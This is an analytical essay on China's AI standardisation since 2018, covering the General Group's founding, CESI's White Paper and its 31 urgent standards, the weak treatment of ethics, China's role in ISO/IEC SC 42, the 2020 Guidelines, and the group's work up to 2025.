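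Pan Yunhe, who already led the 2017 Plan's advisory committee, also headed the expert advisory group.

CESI set out the General Group's remit in the 2018 White Paper. The group drafts China's plans, policy measures and standards system for AI. It coordinates the technical content of national AI standards and decides with the committees how to divide responsibilities among them. It also links general AI standards to those for particular industries, runs pilots and training, and organises China's part in international work. It can set up task groups for particular subjects.

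Sorting out responsibilities was probably the most useful of these jobs, because the committees' work overlapped so much. But the group cannot approve standards under its remit, and the technical committees still drafted them. CESI supplied both the head and the secretariat, so an MIIT institute ran the daily work of a body that SAC had created.

### Why SAC acted in January 2018

The Herald report calls the founding a response to the Action Plan. CESI also urged everyone involved to carry out the standards provisions of both plans. But neither plan had asked for a coordinating body, and five weeks is very little time to design one, settle its membership with companies and universities, and get it approved.

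The White Paper also points to earlier work, because CESI had probably started drafting it well before December. CESI published it on 24 January, about six weeks after the Action Plan, but it may have been ready sooner. Han (2018), writing for the technology site Synced, linked to a copy whose web address contains the date 18 January, the day of the founding. Thirty organisations contributed, including the Chinese subsidiaries of IBM, Intel and Panasonic, and the inventory of standards alone takes up ten pages. CESI must have added the references to the Action Plan late in the drafting.

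MIIT could have influenced the White Paper even if it was drafted early. The ministry's science and technology department helped guide the White Paper, and the Action Plan's document number suggests that the same department issued it. Officials there could have shaped both texts before either was public, which would explain the similarities even if the published Action Plan had no influence on the White Paper.

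CESI said the group was created because the work of the technical committees overlapped. This is a good explanation of why SAC set up a group above the five existing committees. The group could at least try to settle the boundaries between them, while a sixth committee would have added more. But the overlap was not new, so it does not explain why SAC acted when it did.

The international calendar better explains the timing. In January 2018 the American National Standards Institute was already recruiting American experts for SC 42, whose first meeting was set for 18 to 20 April in Beijing, according to ANSI's *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). SAC set up the General Group exactly three months before the meeting opened and put it in charge of organising China's international work. The evidence is circumstantial, because CESI mentions the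 meeting in the White Paper without connecting it to the group. TC 28 could also have prepared for the meeting by itself, though only with authority over its own field.

Overlap therefore best explains why SAC created the kind of group it did, and the Beijing meeting best explains the timing. The plans gave SAC an authority to cite and made AI a safe subject for officials to spend time on. That may have mattered a good deal, but there is little sign that the plans determined the group's design.

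### The 31 urgent standards

The White Paper also contains the group's first agenda, a standards system with six parts. Foundations are at the bottom and industry applications at the top, while safety and ethics run alongside all the others. CESI used this system to draw up a list of 31 standards that China urgently needed and on which work had not formally begun.

| Part of the system | Urgent standards | Subjects |
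|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 3 | Terminology; reference architecture; grading and evaluating AI systems |
| Platforms and support | 6 | Four on AI computing platforms; one on computing near the user's device; one on chip performance |
| Key technologies | 17 | Eight on voice; four on computer vision; three on virtual and augmented reality; two on machine learning |
| Products and services | 1 | Customer-service robots |
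| Applications | 3 | Two on smart homes; one on medical imaging |
| Safety and ethics | 1 | Security "situational awareness" |

Several items on the list closely match the Action Plan, which set accuracy targets for recognising speech and for working out what a speaker wants. The list includes a test standard for each. It also includes standards for systems that identify people on video, smart homes and neural-network chips, all of which MIIT wanted to promote. The medical imaging standard could have clarified what MIIT's contradictory error rates meant, although its title mentions technical requirements, not a test method.

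The voice standards show why a standard's close fit with MIIT's plan is weak evidence that the plan caused it. One of the eight is Part 1 of a series on voice systems and covers general specifications. Parts 2 to 5, on smart homes, customer service, mobile devices and cars, were already under way, with project numbers from 2015. The committee would have needed Part 1 to complete its series even if MIIT had never published a plan.

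The list also differs from the Action Plan in places. It has nothing on connected cars, drones or machine translation, three of the Action Plan's eight product groups, although CESI refers to separate guidelines for car standards. It does include a data format for adding augmented-reality effects to faces, as video apps do. ByteDance contributed to the White Paper, and this item looks more like a company's request than a ministry's, though CESI does not record who proposed which item.

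CESI's rule was to begin with what was urgent and what was mature. This favored voice, because Chinese companies had products on sale and TC 28 had already published five standards. Safety and ethics were at a disadvantage because they had few existing standards to build on.

### What CESI wrote about safety and ethics

None of the 31 items is about ethics. The only one listed under safety and ethics concerns situational awareness, in the network security sense MIIT had used a month earlier. One other item, a safety test for virtual-reality headsets, has *anquan* in its title.

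This selection is narrow for a document with a whole chapter on safety, ethics and privacy. Ding (2018) translated the chapter into English in *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'*. CESI begins by arguing that an AI system, once running, makes decisions without further instructions, and its designers may not be able to predict the results. It adds that nuclear technology needs expensive infrastructure that a state can watch, while anyone with the skills can build an AI program, and its spread is hard to track. CESI concludes that the design goals of AI must agree with the interests and morals of most people, so that a system still makes fairly safe decisions in unfamiliar settings.

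The chapter also says that developers, manufacturers, service providers and users should each have defined rights and duties, and that people should know how and why a system reached a decision. Otherwise, nobody can work out who was at fault. CESI gives the example of a university that trains an admissions algorithm on past decisions that discriminated by sex. The algorithm then repeats the discrimination and may make it worse. CESI also admits that the industry is less transparent because it protects trade secrets.

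CESI considers consent insufficient to protect privacy because AI can infer things people never agreed to disclose, including facts about their friends and relatives. It also warns that government departments may misuse personal data, an unusual warning from a state institute.

CESI did not explain why the list leaves out ethics. Elsewhere in the White Paper, it warned, as a general challenge for AI standards, that ethics and safety standards tend to lag behind technology and that this would lead to more disagreement. Such standards are also harder to write, because a committee cannot test whether a design respects human interests as easily as it can test whether a smart speaker understood a command. CESI also thought ethical requirements needed broad public agreement first. For the longer term, it proposed research on ethical design, safety risks and safety assessment.

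But CESI also wrote that systems which could endanger people need standards and evaluation before they are widely used, advice meant to prevent such a lag. Work could have started, since CESI itself reported that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had already approved seven standards projects on topics such as ethical design, transparency and algorithmic bias. Wu Wenjun, a deputy head of the General Group, told the Herald that work on basic, technical and ethics standards would go "hand in hand", but the list did not reflect that.

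### The case for standards, and the Beijing meeting

The official case for AI standards was mostly commercial. CESI argued that standards would speed up the sale of new technology, raise the quality of products such as smart speakers and service robots, and stop large companies from locking in users. A company that controls a popular deep-learning framework, the software that developers use to build models, can make it hard for customers to take their data elsewhere, and common formats would make switching easier. CESI also argued that standards would protect users, giving self-driving cars and leaked fingerprints as examples.

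CESI also saw a chance for China to set standards abroad if it moved quickly, because it and other countries were starting from roughly the same point. An executive apparently from iFlytek told the Herald that the industry first needed an agreed framework and then a definition of what counts as intelligent. A Huawei vice-president wanted the standard-setters to take account of open-source software, which was already a standard in practice.

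SC 42 met in Beijing that April. One of its first decisions was to endorse taking over its parent committee's work on big data, which moved to SC 42 on 7 May, according to the *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2020). DigiChina reported that the official Chinese summary of the meeting indicated that the authorities saw standards as a way to lead the international governance of AI safety and ethics.

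In their DigiChina essay, Jeffrey Ding, Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks worried that if Chinese officials and experts succeeded, policy might shift towards the interests of "government-driven technical organizations" and weaken the independent civil society groups that inform the debate in North America and Europe.

The White Paper's list of contributors partly supports them. It has 21 companies and nine universities, research institutes and technical centres, but no consumer or civil rights group. *China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (Zhu, 2024) calls the approach "state-guided but enterprise-led", which fits the list better than "government-driven" because so many of the contributors are companies. The distinction makes little difference to civil society groups, which are absent either way.

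Chinese influence has since grown unevenly. CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) credits China with leading nine of SC 42's 81 standards, against 31 for the EU and eight for the United States. China has over 100 registered experts there, and the United States has over 400. At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, China led 96 of the 100 standards on AI in multimedia. Leading a standard does not guarantee control of its content, but these figures suggest that the three authors' worry applies more to the ITU than to SC 42.

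### From the first list to the 2020 Guidelines

The General Group returned to ethics in 2019 with a report on the ethical risks of AI, which placed no requirements on companies. The next official agenda was the Standardization Administration of China's (SAC) *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (the 2020 Guidelines). The drafters completed the document on 27 July 2020, and SAC issued it on 4 August.

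The first agenda lasted fairly well. The 2020 Guidelines have eight parts instead of six, mainly because the drafters divided platforms and key technologies into two parts each. The Guidelines also name sixteen industries for AI standards, from farming to courts and gaming, and state that the choice follows the State Council's 2017 Plan and current trends. This draws on the Plan more directly than anything in the list of 31.

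Progress on the standards themselves looks slower. The first three items on the 2018 list were terminology, a reference architecture and the grading of AI systems, and all three subjects were still among the standards to develop in August 2020. The drafters also set a 2021 target of finishing preparatory research on more than 20 key standards, including some on ethics. This research comes before drafting, so meeting the target would not have produced a standard by that date.

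Security received far more attention than in 2018. The 2020 Guidelines divide it into six branches:

- basic concepts and requirements
- data, algorithms and models
- technology and systems
- management and services
- testing and evaluation
- products and applications

The last branch starts with everyday products such as smart door locks and speakers. The branch on models covers their reliability, but the security and ethics part does not mention explaining a model's decisions. CESI had considered such explanations essential for deciding who was liable.

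Ethics gets only a short paragraph. It calls for standards on how AI services affect traditional morality and the legal order, and names healthcare, transport and emergency rescue as the main areas for research. These are sensible places to start because mistakes there can kill people, but the paragraph does not explain what an ethics standard would require or how anyone would test it.

On 18 March 2020, SAC also approved a subcommittee of TC 28 dedicated to writing AI standards. It held its first full meeting on 6 August, two days after the 2020 Guidelines came out. More than 70 experts attended in person and 300 online, SESEC (2020) reported. The subcommittee is the Chinese counterpart of SC 42, and its field includes risk management, trustworthiness and governance. China Policy's *New AI standards committee emphasises global collaboration* wrongly places the subcommittee under TC 260,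 the information security committee.

For more than two years, China had a group to coordinate AI standards but no committee whose main job was to write them, which may help explain why the basic standards took so long. When the subcommittee started, CESI took charge of its working group on terminology and other basic standards, according to SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Basic Standards Working Group*.

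### The General Group since 2020

The General Group's standing had risen by July 2021. SAC and MIIT departments had guided the 2018 White Paper, but the General Group and the new subcommittee guided CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021). The arrangement was rather circular, since CESI both wrote the paper and housed the General Group's secretariat.

In its July 2025 report, CESI describes the General Group's role in almost the same terms as in 2018. The group still coordinates AI standards work, drafts plans and policy measures, and harmonises the content of national standards, while other bodies draft the standards themselves. CESI also wants its task groups to study new topics as they come up.

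The coordinating job is now much larger. In 2018 CESI described five committees working on AI. By 2025 it listed thirteen domestic bodies, including committees for coal, steel, finance, and oil and gas, as well as MIIT's own AI committee. CESI is a vice-chair of the MIIT committee, so it is formally on both sides of any dispute between that committee and the national ones. This may make agreement easier, but it also means CESI is not a neutral coordinator.

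The agenda has changed more than the group has. CESI counts 21 national standards on safety and governance, some finished and others only proposed. Fourteen have titles beginning with "Cybersecurity Technology" and cover topics including generative AI services, training data, AI agents and the protection of minors. Only one has ethics in its title. It concerns the committees that review the ethics of scientific work, and it was still a proposal in July 2025.

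CESI also lists a planned standard for evaluating the alignment of large language models. Alignment usually means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend or value. This is close to what CESI argued in 2018, that the goals of AI should agree with the interests of most people. CESI's security benchmark for large models lists "value alignment" next to legal compliance and privacy. The planned standard may therefore deal as much with content the state forbids as with systems that pursue the wrong goals.
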